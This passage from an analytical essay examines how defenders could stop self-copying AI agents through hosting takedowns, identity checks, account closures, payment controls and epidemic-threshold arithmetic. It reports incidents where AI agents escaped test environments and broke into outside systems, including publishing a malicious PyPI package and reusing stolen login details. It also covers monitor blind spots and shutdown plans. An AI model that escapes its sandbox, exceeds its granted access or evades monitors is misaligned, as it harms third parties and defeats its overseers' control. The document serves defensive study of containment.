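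Stark Industries, another host, had even more warning. News of EU sanctions against the company behind it leaked nearly two weeks before the announcement in May 2025, and by the time the sanctions arrived, its network belonged to a new Dutch-controlled business. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that Dutch investigators arrested two men and seized more than 800 servers on 18 May 2026.

Seizing hardware has a more immediate effect. On 12 November 2025, Dutch police seized about 250 physical servers from a different bulletproof host, which took thousands of virtual servers offline at once, according to TechRadar's *Bulletproof hosting service shut down in massive police sting*. If agents had been renting those servers, the police would have removed every copy there that day. But the host had already served customers for about three years, since 2022, and had turned up in more than 80 investigations.

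Sanctions sometimes come after a service has already been taken down. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the U.S. Treasury sanctioned First VPN Service, which it accuses of serving ransomware groups, in July 2026. European and North American authorities had dismantled the service in May. Sanctions imposed after a takedown can't speed up the removal, though they may make it harder for the operators to start again.

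### Identity checks for cloud customers

In November 2025, nine government agencies from six countries, led by the U.S. cybersecurity agency CISA, published *Bulletproof Defense*, advice on dealing with bulletproof hosts. It recommends that internet providers keep and share lists of malicious addresses and filter traffic to and from them, but warns against blocking a whole network, because bulletproof hosts often rent space among legitimate customers. It also suggests blocking a host's malicious addresses for a fixed period, such as 90 days, and then asking for confirmation that the abusive customers have gone.

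The agencies also recommend know-your-customer checks, in which providers collect proof of identity, bank details and company records before renting out infrastructure, and test whether a customer's contact details work. The U.S. Department of Commerce proposed in January 2024 requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, but the agencies' guidance, published almost two years later, still presents such checks as voluntary good practice. U.S. agencies helped write the guidance, and agencies from Britain, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the Netherlands also signed it.

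Identity checks would mainly lower the copying rate, b, by making each new account slower or more expensive to open. They could also shorten lifetimes, because a company that knows who holds an account can close all of that customer's other accounts. Neither effect would be large if a person lent the agent a real identity.

One small piece of evidence on how sign-up checks affect an AI agent comes from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In one test, the model Claude Mythos 5 tried to open an account with PyPI, a public library of Python software. It needed an email address to open the account, and a phone number to get the email address. The model tried several ways of getting money to pay for a number and failed, but eventually got an account anyway. This suggests that weak checks delay an agent without stopping it. PyPI asked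 only for contact details, however, so the test doesn't cover the stronger checks that the agencies recommend.

### File-only agents and the companies they depend on

The files that distinguish one file-only agent from another can total about 50 kilobytes, and the software that runs them is free to download. Current models can already set up a server and install that software, so a file-only population could appear well before models can steal and run their own weights.

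Besides the hosting, AI and payment companies that could cut such an agent off, security researchers could look for flaws in its software.

Cutting off an agent depends on somebody noticing it. To a hosting company, a file-only agent looks like many ordinary apps: a small server that exchanges text with an AI company. The host could look for servers that suddenly start creating others, but that would also flag growing businesses and spammers who have nothing to do with AI.

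The AI company sees far more than the cloud host. A language model keeps no memory between requests, so the agent's software has to resend the relevant instructions and notes at each step, and the company running the model receives much of what defines the agent. But the large number of accounts makes abusers hard to find. Suppose a company serves ten million accounts that run agents, 100 of them belong to a self-copying population, and a monitor wrongly flags one innocent account in a thousand. Staff would then have to sort through about 10,000 false alarms to find at most 100 real cases.

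Closing accounts can be more effective than removing copies. Copying the files takes almost no time, so the number of copies is a poor guide to whether a file-only population will last. If many copies share an account, it makes more sense to count accounts. Suppose the AI company closes an account after ten days on average, and the copies using it open one new account every 20 days. R is then 0.5 per account, so the population dies out no matter how many copies each account supports.

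That calculation assumes the agent can't get a model elsewhere. In practice, many companies sell access to models, and several may offer the same openly available one. Reid and colleagues argue more generally that on the open internet, where no central authority governs agents, control moves away from the organisation that deployed an agent and towards shared rules, public infrastructure and collective action. An AI company can reliably end its own service to an agent, but this stops the agent only if other suppliers do the same or their models aren't good enough to keep it going. A partial effort may also leave behind the copies that are hardest to find, a danger discussed in a later section.

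Dependence on suppliers also limits the harm. A file-only agent would most likely cause the trouble that computer viruses and scammers already cause, such as fraud, spam and wasted computing power. The harm could become more serious if openly available models improved enough to run such agents for long periods, because no single company could then stop them by refusing their requests.

Since anyone can start a file-only agent, defenders could in principle release friendly ones to hunt for the others. Friendly agents would have no special privileges, though, because they would look like any other customer to a hosting company. They would also spend money on searching that a rival could spend on copying itself. AI companies could compensate by funding friendly agents and giving them digital signatures that expire, but a friendly agent that copied itself might change in the process and become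 harmful.

### How long agents went unnoticed in 2026

Two disclosures in July 2026 give unusually detailed evidence on detection. During an OpenAI test of how well its models could exploit security flaws, agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. After OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. A misconfiguration had left the internet connection open in Anthropic's tests.

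These incidents were break-ins, not self-replication. The models kept running on infrastructure that the developers could switch off, so the incidents are a fair guide to how quickly a company might cut off a file-only agent, but a poor guide for an agent that carries its own weights.

| What happened | Who noticed, and when | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| A Claude model published a malicious package on PyPI | PyPI's automatic checks | about an hour |
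| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from 11 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July | at most five days |
| The same break-in | OpenAI, on 20 July | nine days |
| Claude models broke into real systems, the earliest in April | Anthropic, on 24 July | about three months |

An hour was too long in PyPI's case because fifteen real systems had run the package by then. The model used login details from one of them, a security company's scanner, to get further into that company's infrastructure.

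Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes this largely to the company's own AI tools. But Claude models broke into three other organisations, and neither of the two that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had detected anything.

Most of Anthropic's delay passed before anyone searched the logs, which had been there for months. A competitor's disclosure prompted Anthropic to start a review on 23 July, and it had found all three incidents by the next day.

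OpenAI, by contrast, did have warnings. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI writes that agents in earlier training runs had reached the internet by 26 May and that an internal team noticed some of this around the same time. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents probing the internal network. Staff traced it to the security test and advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had brought down a shared software server, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. They rebuilt the server, and the tests resumed on 7 July. By 8 July agents were on the internet again, and on 11 July they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

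Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI accepts that some of them could have led to an earlier response.

OpenAI also says its current monitor, which reads the reasoning a model writes out as it works, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The claim is believable but not especially reassuring. OpenAI made it in hindsight, knowing what to look for. Agents had also been on the internet for three days before the breach, so an alarm one day ahead could still have come two days after they got out. And the alert on 27 June had come two weeks before the breach, so a better alarm would have helped only if somebody had then stopped the test.

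Once OpenAI decided to act, it moved much faster. The decisive alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. By 23 July they had reportedly shut down everything that used the family of models involved. But they did not find and shut down the last version of the model until 29 July, ten days after the alert, even though OpenAI owned or controlled the machines and wanted the models off.

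Stopping the agents wasn't enough while the material they had stored was still available to later agents, as with the infectious documents in the simulations described earlier. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material from the earlier intrusion in a shared storage system and used it to regain administrator access.

A population that doubled every three days would grow eightfold in nine days. But the time until the first detection isn't the average lifetime, L, because defenders should find later copies sooner once they know what to look for, much as Anthropic found all its incidents within a day of starting to look. A long first delay lets the population grow larger before it is detected, and R then depends on how quickly the company finds the remaining copies.

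The companies would probably catch a paying customer's agent sooner than these delays suggest, because both had switched off some of their usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. OpenAI found that its standard filters would have flagged the test activity as unsafe.

### Plans for shutting agents down

OpenAI has since set a target of notifying staff within 30 minutes when a monitor detects something worrying, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If on-call staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the activity. That would cut the response time to about an hour, from the three weeks between the June alert and the July shutdown. The rule also reverses the default from June, when the test continued unless someone saw a reason to stop it. OpenAI is still building a system to end tests automatically when nobody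 responds. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that OpenAI's eventual goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

Anthropic has added real-time monitoring and stronger isolation for its tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026). Anthropic had earlier tested an automatic monitor by running 40 simulated attacks past it ten times each. Axios reports that the monitor missed half of the attacks every time and caught only eight every time. It caught the other 12 on only some trials, so a single pass would have caught between 23% and 47% of the attacks.

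Half of the attacks escaped the monitor in all ten trials, which is more worrying than the average detection rate. If the monitor had caught each attack half the time at random, only about one in a thousand would have escaped every trial. The monitor therefore had blind spots that repeated checks didn't fix. For a self-copying population, such blind spots resemble the earlier example in which 10% of copies lived ten times as long as the rest and eventually took over. Anthropic designed the attacks to be difficult, and the test involved the older model Claude Opus 4.6, so the figures may not describe its current monitoring. The research nonprofit METR also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

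Few leading AI companies have published a plan for shutting down a model that resists human control, according to a Guidelight AI Standards report cited in SecureWorld's *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Exposes a Real AI Containment Gap* (2026). Some may have unpublished plans, but hosting companies and rival AI companies can't easily coordinate around plans they haven't seen.

Businesses that use agents can buy their own off switches. MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt a single request, one agent or a whole company's account by blocking the credentials the agent needs. This presumably works only for agents that the business has connected to the system, so it wouldn't stop a copy running on an account that nobody knows about.

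In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed a more far-reaching measure in which advanced AI chips would need a valid licence to run. Whoever controlled the licences could stop the chips by letting their licences lapse. Unlike closing an account, this could stop an agent that carries its own model weights and runs on a stolen server, which no AI company controls. Versions of the technology exist, but the think tank acknowledges that it would have to become much harder to tamper with and that countries with access to the chips would need to agree to use it. The proposal covers only cutting-edge chips, so it would leave out the television boxes and other household devices that worry Zhou and Freeman most.

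## Can cutting off payments stop an online operation?

An agent that loses one supplier can go to another as long as it has money, so defenders may do better to block its payments than to cut off individual suppliers. This has worked against some online businesses. In 2011 and 2012, complaints to card networks badly disrupted the trade in counterfeit software, at little cost to the people complaining. Payment controls have done much less against ransomware gangs, which collect hundreds of millions of dollars a year in cryptocurrency. They can also do very little about an agent on hijacked machines, because it doesn't need to pay anyone.

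### Three banks behind most spam

Spam is usually an advertisement, and someone has to collect the customer's money. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced which banks received it. They gathered nearly a billion web links from spam sent between August and October 2010, visited the online shops behind them, and bought medicines, imitation luxury goods and counterfeit software. A card payment goes from the customer's bank to the seller's bank through a network such as Visa. The bank that had issued the researchers' cards told them which banks had received their payments.

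The 76 purchases that could be traced went to just 13 banks. Three banks handled the payments for more than 95% of the goods that spam advertised. The 95% is an extrapolation, because it weights each group of shops by how much spam advertised it and assumes that all shops in a group used the same bank. The purchases supported that assumption well, with only two exceptions.

Domain registration was also concentrated, with a single company having registered almost 40% of the advertised domain names. But a seller could replace a domain name for under a dollar, and there were thousands of hosting companies and millions of hijacked computers to choose from. A new arrangement with a bank took days or weeks, and the researchers found no middleman who could provide one in less than five days. Over the next four months, many sellers changed banks, but only one bank appeared that wasn't already on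 the list.

Levchenko and colleagues therefore proposed that American banks refuse to pay the sellers' banks for these goods. A few test purchases would keep the list of banks up to date, and defenders could probably update it faster than sellers could find new banks.

### What happened when companies complained

In November 2011, companies whose products were being counterfeited began making test purchases and complaining to the card networks, which identified the seller's bank and told it to act or face fines. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (*Priceless*, 2012) were already buying from 40 groups of shops, 25 selling medicines and 15 selling software. They completed 429 orders over two years and obtained the dates of about 170 complaints, so they could compare sellers' accounts that drew a complaint with those that didn't.

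An account could last a long time if nobody complained about it, and one drug seller used the same one for over a year. After a complaint, all but a handful of accounts disappeared within 30 days. The table shows what happened when the researchers ordered again from the same seller after an account had gone out of use.

| Goods | Complaint | Accounts | Paid through the same bank | Paid through another bank | No further order succeeded |
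|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | No | 141 | 35% | 47% | 18% |
| Medicines | Yes | 32 | 9% | 78% | 13% |
| Software | No | 44 | 41% | 41% | 18% |
| Software | Yes | 16 | 13% | 50% | 38% |

(The percentages are recalculated from the study's counts.)

Complaints clearly forced sellers to change banks. They didn't make drug sellers any more likely to stop selling, at least by this measure. Software sellers stopped about twice as often after a complaint, but there were only 16 accounts, so the difference could be chance.

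The better evidence on software comes from the sellers. OEMPay, one such group, told its advertisers in late November 2011 that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. Someone on a Russian-language forum soon wrote that every such group had closed. That was an exaggeration. Two groups kept their accounts by dropping the complaining company's products, which left it with no grounds for a complaint. A Latvian bank that several software sellers used also collapsed that month for unrelated reasons, so the complaints were not the only cause of the disruption.

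McCoy and colleagues think the software campaign did better because one manufacturer went after every group and every new account. The drug campaign was less thorough and faced a larger, more profitable trade. Software sellers were still trying out new banks when McCoy and colleagues' data end in mid-2012, about eight months after the complaints began. The disruption therefore outlasted the six weeks that Vu and colleagues measured after police seized DDoS-for-hire sites, but the data don't show how long it continued after mid-2012.

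Park (2016), in *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals*, measured an attempt to undermine payments to DDoS-for-hire sites and concluded that such attempts could work by limiting what the operators could do and making it riskier for them to accept money.

Each complaint required a test purchase that cost a few tens of dollars. The seller lost income while looking for a new bank and often lost the money that the old bank was holding. Banks commonly hold back 10% of a risky seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds, and in many cases more than $1 million was at stake. Sellers also drove away real customers by trying to screen out investigators. After one drug group began demanding photo identification, one of its advertisers reported that only about a tenth of orders were going through.

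### What the same pressure would do to an agent

Delays like these could matter a lot to an agent whose income barely exceeds its costs. In the earlier invented example, a copy that earns $120 a day, costs $100 a day to run, lasts 30 days and costs $300 to start has an R of 2. Suppose its bank withholds 10% of its income for 90 days. The copy then receives $108 a day while it runs, and R falls to 0.8. The bank releases the withheld money after the copy has gone, so the money helps the population only if later copies can collect it.

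Now suppose instead that the copy loses a week's income while it opens a new account. Its average income drops to $92 a day, and it can't pay for its own server. Losing two and a half days' income a month would be enough to bring R down to 1.

A more profitable agent could withstand losing a week's income. If the same copy earned $200 a day, R would start at 10 and stay above 5 after the loss. Payment controls are therefore most useful against agents that are close to breaking even. In public tests, most agents that try to run a business are close to that point.

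Finding the agent would also be harder than finding a counterfeiter. A counterfeiter has to advertise, and the company whose product it copies has a reason to buy a copy and complain. Nobody has that reason when an agent writes reports or fixes software for willing clients. The card networks also had a rule against selling counterfeit goods. To cut off payments to agents, they would need a rule about agents and a way to recognise their accounts.

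### Ransoms in cryptocurrency

Some of the counterfeit sellers who lost their card payments tried Bitcoin in 2012. By all accounts it didn't save their businesses, because their customers expected to pay by card and had little reason to take the trouble of using Bitcoin. Extortion is different because the victim pays in whatever form the criminal asks for.

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. FinCEN, the part of the US Treasury that receives banks' reports of suspicious payments, counted about $1.1 billion in ransoms for 2023 and $734 million for 2024 in *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025). Bitcoin accounted for 97% of the reported payments. Bitcoin payments don't pass through a network of banks that could refuse them, as Visa can refuse a card payment.

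The one-third fall in ransom payments in 2024 followed police operations against two of the largest gangs, ALPHV/BlackCat in December 2023 and LockBit in February 2024. The number of attacks fell by only 2%. Some of the drop may reflect late reporting, because FinCEN counted reports filed up to 1 February 2025, which left banks little time to report attacks from late 2024.

Figures from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, show no further fall in ransomware payments in 2025. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* reports that the company had counted $820 million for the year so far and expected a final total of $900 million. Both figures are close to those for 2024, whose total started at $813 million and grew to $892 million as the company identified more payments.

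Total ransomware revenue stayed flat although far fewer victims paid. The share of victims who paid fell from 63.8% in 2024 to 28.8% in 2025, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*, which cites Chainalysis. But gangs claimed 50% more attacks, and the median payment rose from $12,738 to $59,565.

A fall that steep in one year deserves some suspicion, because estimates of this share depend heavily on who is counted:

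| Whose figure | Which victims | Share that paid |
|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis, 2025 | Victims of ransomware attacks worldwide | 28% |
| Proofpoint, July 2026 | Organisations that had faced extortion, worldwide | 54% |
| Coveware, third quarter of 2026 | Its own cases, where criminals only stole data | just over 20% |

(The Proofpoint figure comes from SC Media's *Ransomware payments fail to prevent repeat attacks, new data shows* (2026), and the last from Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026).)

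Coveware helps companies respond to extortion, so its clients may be better prepared than most. Its cases also leave out victims who can't work until they get their files back, and those victims have a much stronger reason to pay.

Whatever the true share, most refusals were the victims' own decisions. Companies got better at recovering from attacks, regulators discouraged payment, and criminals often broke their promises to delete stolen data. These factors limited payments by persuading victims not to pay, rather than by blocking transfers. They haven't made the criminals give up so far. Gangs claimed 4,641 attacks in the first half of 2026, 6% more than a year earlier, according to Inside IT's *35 Schweizer Ransomware-Opfer im ersten Halbjahr* (2026), though gangs may exaggerate their activity because they benefit from appearing active.

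### Sanctions and frozen coins

Governments have tried to recreate control similar to the card networks' by acting against exchanges, which trade cryptocurrency for ordinary money. On 6 March 2025, US, German and Finnish authorities seized the web domain of Garantex, an exchange that had lost its Estonian licence in 2022, and froze more than $26 million. According to Willkie (2025), a law firm's summary of the case, Garantex reportedly moved its customers and funds to a successor, Grinex. The US Treasury sanctioned Grinex that August. Finance Magnates' *US Sanctions Russia's Crypto Exchange, Executives Over $100 Million in Illicit Transactions* reports the Treasury's view that the move let Garantex keep operating despite sanctions.

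Bulletproof hosts followed much the same pattern when they changed names after sanctions. The frozen sum was also tiny compared with the whole trade. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) reports a Chainalysis estimate that criminals laundered more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, over 3,000 times the frozen sum. That ratio alone isn't enough to judge a single operation, because an exchange under threat of seizure may also lose cautious customers. Nobody has published a count of those customers.

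Stablecoins are cryptocurrencies whose issuers promise to keep them at the value of an ordinary currency, usually the dollar. They give defenders more control because an issuer can freeze coins that somebody else holds. Tether, the largest issuer, has frozen funds linked to scams, terrorist financing and sanctions evasion. *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* says this can make stablecoins a poor choice for criminals. But the power to freeze coins has hardly mattered for ransomware, since only one of the roughly 3,550 ransom payments that FinCEN could sort by currency was in Tether.

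### Who is behind an agent's payment

Payment companies have started to build systems for AI agents, but only some of these systems link payments to a person. Visa and Mastercard each announced one that does in April 2025. In both, an agent pays with a digital credential tied to a customer's card, so a bank has already checked the identity of whoever is responsible for the bill and can cancel the credential. An agent with no person behind it couldn't get a credential legitimately, though a person could lend it theirs.

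The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase launched a different kind of system, x402, a month later. It lets software pay for a web service in stablecoins without opening an account with the seller. The seller may therefore not know who is paying, and control over payments passes to the coin's issuer and the exchanges where people buy coins. Those exchanges normally check identities.

So far, people have mostly settled the question for the agents, as Andon Labs did by giving its AI-run businesses their bank accounts.

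### Could sellers refuse to supply an agent with processors?

An agent with money still has to find someone who will sell or rent it processors. Commenters on the forum LessWrong argued about this in 2024 under Segerie's post *We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication and adaptation*. The post treats an agent's ability to pay for cloud processors as one of the main variables. If a processor costs a dollar an hour and an agent can reliably earn that much, the number of copies could grow until it levels off, and the agent might then be as hard to get rid of as an endemic virus.

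One commenter thought it would be hard to stop agents from making money through crime but relatively easy to stop them from paying for computing power. The commenter added that the more work the agents did, the easier they would be to detect.

Others doubted the second part because defenders would have to control sales and rentals of machines with eight H100 processors, which many companies supplied with hardly any identity checks. One commenter had rented three such machines the week before without being asked for identification. Another pointed out that many processors were already in places that nobody tracked, and that some countries might keep looser rules to attract business.

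The two sides disagreed less than this suggests. The most skeptical commenter also thought that governments could shut agents out of most of the supply, and claimed only that eliminating the agents completely might be difficult. But a population of agents can die out even if some sellers never cooperate, as long as those sellers are so few, expensive or slow to deal with that R stays below 1. Neither side asked how much of the supply would have to be cut off for that to happen.

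The ransomware figures support the first commenter's view about crime. Police disrupted two leading gangs and most victims in some samples stopped paying, but ransomware gangs still took in a total of around $900 million a year.

On paying for processors, I'd side with the doubters for now.

The card networks succeeded because two companies could punish any bank that broke their rules, and because sellers took days or longer to find a new bank. No comparable body has power over the companies that rent out processors, and identity checks on cloud customers are still largely voluntary. MaxiDed's merchants could choose from hundreds of hosting companies, but mostly for cheap servers. Far fewer companies can supply eight H200s, so an agent with a large model might find it harder to replace a supplier. If those companies had to identify their customers or risk losing their own supply of chips,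 the first commenter could prove right.

Another reply to *We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication and adaptation* argued that agents spending large sums would have to fool law enforcement. The ransomware gangs' history suggests that such sums attract the police, but slowly. FinCEN links about $395 million in payments between 2022 and 2024 to ALPHV/BlackCat and $252 million to LockBit. Much of that presumably came in before the police acted.

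None of these controls slows the copying or shortens the lifetime of an agent that runs its own model on hijacked machines, because it doesn't rent anything. Payment controls could persuade a person who releases an agent for profit to give up, as Monero's changes did with many cryptojackers, but existing copies would keep running until somebody removed them.

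## Which changes would lower or remove the threshold?

The epidemic threshold is always R = 1, but how quickly defenders must remove copies to stay below it depends on how fast the agent copies itself. For the population that doubles every three days, they had to keep the average lifetime of a copy below 4.3 days. If copying became twice as fast, that limit would fall to 2.2 days. On machines that nobody ever cleans, a copy lasts indefinitely, so even very slow copying is enough for the population to grow, and there is effectively no threshold.

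### Eight changes and what they act on

Each change can affect the copying rate (b), the lifetime of a copy (L) or the supply of hosts (machines that could run a copy). An agent succeeds less often at copying itself when hosts are rare.

| Change | Copying rate | Lifetime | Supply of hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper inference and smaller models | up | up | up |
| More devices without updates | up | up | up |
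| More freely available exploits | up | little effect | up |
| No central control point | little effect | up | little effect |
| Adaptation by the agent | up | up | up |
| Faster patching | down | down, if it also removes the agent | down |
| Monitoring by internet and hosting providers | little effect | down | little effect |
| Payment checks (rented machines only) | down | down | down |

Smaller models could make each copy last much longer. A copy spread over 15 television boxes, as in Anthropic's test, can fail when it loses any one of them. If an equally capable model needed only five boxes, a copy would last three times as long and R would triple. Faster processing would also shorten installation. To anticipate this change, defenders need to know the cheapest hardware on which a model can replicate from start to finish, which general test scores don't measure.

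Devices that don't receive updates give an agent more hosts and stay available for longer. If an agent tries devices at random, doubling the share that is vulnerable roughly doubles b. The manufacturer also can't remove copies with an update, so only the owner or the internet provider can act.

An exploit is a program or method that takes advantage of a security flaw. The agents in the Toronto experiment produced a copy in about a third of their attempts on vulnerable machines, so better exploits for those machines could only about triple b. Exploits that worked on machines that are secure today could raise b much more. Where one machine in ten is vulnerable, an exploit that worked on every machine could raise b tenfold.

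A central control point lets defenders shut down the whole population at once, however fast it was growing. Without one, they have to remove copies faster than new ones are made until none are left.

The effect of adaptation is the hardest to estimate. The notes that agents left for their successors in Anthropic's tests could nearly double R, but no experiment has tested whether agents also learn to last longer.

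If patching makes a share p of the potential hosts permanently immune, R falls to (1 − p)R, so defenders need to patch more than 1 − 1/R of the hosts to bring R below 1. That share is a third at R = 1.5, half at R = 2 and 80% at R = 5. Code Red's R would have been about 38 if infections had lasted a day, and patching a third of the machines would have lowered it only to about 25.

The same arithmetic applies when a provider's monitoring detects a share p of the copies before they reproduce. A provider that detects only a tenth of them, like the one in the Mirai trial, lowers R by just 10% even if it quarantines those copies instantly. It would gain more from better detection than from a faster response, since finding half the copies would halve R.

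Payment checks can push an agent that barely covers its rent below the threshold, but they do nothing about one on hijacked machines.

These effects multiply. Three measures that each cut R by 30% would together cut it by about two thirds, enough to stop a population whose R started at 2.9 from growing. For the same reason, modest improvements in success rate, hardware and lifetime could be enough for an agent to cross the threshold without a breakthrough, if they arrived together.

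### What if powerful exploits became common?

In April 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers published exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed. Within two months, WannaCry and NotPetya, the best-known worms of that year, had used them. Halstead and Righetti, of the nonprofit Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), treat this sudden increase in the supply of exploits as an unusual natural experiment. They conclude that the main obstacle to building a destructive worm is developing an "elite exploit", meaning one that spreads without anyone clicking on anything, gives the attacker extensive control, and works on widely used software.

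They then tried to estimate what would happen if AI removed the obstacle. They and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed cybersecurity experts and "superforecasters" (people with unusually good forecasting records) in waves of 17 to 21 respondents between July 2025 and January 2026. The respondents had read an earlier version of the report.

The respondents compared two futures. In one, AI stopped improving. In the other, a study at the end of 2025 found that a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, working alone and full-time for three months, could develop an elite exploit with the help of leading AI models. By default, respondents were to assume that the models had no safeguards and anyone could download them.

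In the second future, the median estimated chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more in damage during 2026 was roughly three times as high. Median expected damage from all such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. In Halstead and Righetti's own model, which counts only the first major attack, the increase is roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. The groups broadly agreed on the size of the risk but disagreed about how willing states would be to launch a worm and how capable mid-level attackers already were.

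With so few respondents, these figures are rough orders of magnitude. They also concern worms that people launch to destroy data, so a tripled chance of a costly attack doesn't mean a tripled R. Much of the extra risk in this scenario comes from more people being able to build a worm. For AI agents, that would mean more first copies, but R depends on what each copy does afterwards. The effect on the supply of hosts applies more directly to agents, because an exploit for widely used software would open many machines to them too.

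Halstead and Righetti also asked about keeping the weights of capable models private and adding safeguards, and about giving vetted defenders the unrestricted model four months before everyone else. The median respondent in both groups expected each policy to reduce the risk, but respondents disagreed widely about how much. They thought safeguards would mostly stop less skilled attackers, and several doubted that four months was long enough.

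How much a four-month head start would help probably depends on the product. Half of the infected MikroTik routers in the cryptojacking study had been patched within 18 days, so a head start could help a lot where a manufacturer produces updates and owners install them. It would do almost nothing for a television box that never gets updates.

The median expert expected AI to reach this level in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti write that both forecasts "now appear conservative", because Anthropic's Claude Mythos was much better at developing exploits than the models available during the survey. They don't think the scenario had arrived by the time they wrote, since no version of Mythos without strong cyber safeguards was public. But they find it hard to rule out that an equally capable model would meet their definition if anyone could download it.

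### Does partial removal breed tougher agents?

Removing most of a population may leave the copies that are hardest to remove. If their descendants inherit that resistance, the next population will be harder to remove than the last. Much the same argument explains how bacteria become resistant to antibiotics.

This happened in the earlier example, where a tenth of the copies lasted ten times as long as the rest. The total fell at first, but the long-lived copies eventually took over.

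However, removing the other copies doesn't by itself make the long-lived ones multiply faster. Partial removal is worse than doing nothing only if it helps the survivors, for instance by freeing machines that the copies were competing for, or by prompting the survivors to change. It also has a benefit that is often left out of this argument, which is that a tougher variant has fewer chances to appear when fewer copies are running. Whatever makes a copy tougher may also make it multiply more slowly. If a copy lasts twice as long because it does everything half as fast, its R is the same as before.

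The history of malware partly supports the argument. In the Mirai trial, the easiest infections were cleaned first, but Conficker infections fell by a steady percentage for years, with little sign that the remaining machines were getting harder to clean.

Operators have also adapted, or the weaker ones have dropped out. DDoS-for-hire sites, for example, came back faster after the second wave of seizures than after the first. Very large attacks increased after the Aisuru takedown, possibly because it freed millions of vulnerable devices for others to use, but too much else was happening to be sure.

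The record contains no clear case of malware becoming more resilient without a person rewriting it. Sality, the closest thing to a test, is evidence against this happening, because its protocol still had the same weaknesses after more than 20 years of incomplete removal.

That isn't much reassurance about AI agents, because an agent that leaves notes for its successors can learn something useful and pass it on, which most conventional malware can't do. I still think the argument is a reason to remove as many copies as possible at once rather than hold back. Defenders should also track how long the remaining copies last, because the number of long-lived copies can grow even as the total falls.

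### If the population is already growing

In the standard model, if cleaned machines can be infected again, a population above the threshold levels off when a share 1 − 1/R of the suitable machines is infected, which is 80% at R = 5, 50% at R = 2 and 17% at R = 1.2. Lowering R is therefore worthwhile even if defenders can't get it below 1, and it also slows the growth while they look for a better defense.

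In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) examines three drastic responses to the most extreme case, in which an AI has spread worldwide or soon will, and poses an imminent and catastrophic threat to people or to the US government. This scenario is far beyond anything in the replication experiments. He considers only actions that the United States could conceivably take alone, quickly and with global effect, so he leaves out measures such as cutting the power to particular data centres.

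The most destructive option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. One detonation would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Ordinary building materials weaken the pulse, perhaps especially those of large data centres, so nobody knows how much equipment would fail. Damage to the power grid could hurt the people fighting the AI more than the AI. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the detonations for an attack and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that this option may not be viable.

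Shutting down the internet would be less destructive, though still enormously harmful, and it may not be possible. Vermeer considers three approaches:

- **Routing.** The largest networks could stop directing traffic, but the United States would need control of nearly all of them at once, and most are probably based abroad.
- **Domain names.** Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers of the system that translates names into numerical addresses, and nine of the twelve have their headquarters in the United States. Stored copies of the records would keep much of the system working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
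- **Physical connections.** Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but there are more than 1,000 exchange points and many private links besides.

Even a complete internet shutdown would only contain the AI, because it would bring b close to zero without shortening L. If copies lasted 4.3 days on average, the internet would have to stay off for about 20 days before 99% of them were gone, and if they lasted 30 days, for more than four months. People would have to organise the clean-up without the internet, and any surviving copies could start spreading again once it came back. A file-only agent would stop as soon as it lost contact with its model, but it could also resume once contact was restored.

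Vermeer's third option is to fight the rogue AI with other software. One type, which he calls digital vermin, would copy itself and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs, in effect reducing the supply of hosts. The other, "hunter/killer AI", would find and delete copies of the rogue AI, which would shorten L. The hunters could run on whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to use whatever hardware it could find. But software independent enough to defeat the rogue AI might also be hard to control, and Vermeer isn't sure it can be both effective and controllable. He thinks this option is more likely to work than the other two, but calls it highly speculative.

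He concludes that none of the three is a reliable solution, so governments should concentrate on prevention and on agreeing plans with other countries beforehand. That follows for the scenario he chose, but it applies much less to a slower outbreak on household devices, where internet providers and owners could handle most of the response and nobody would need to act worldwide within days.

### A rehearsal

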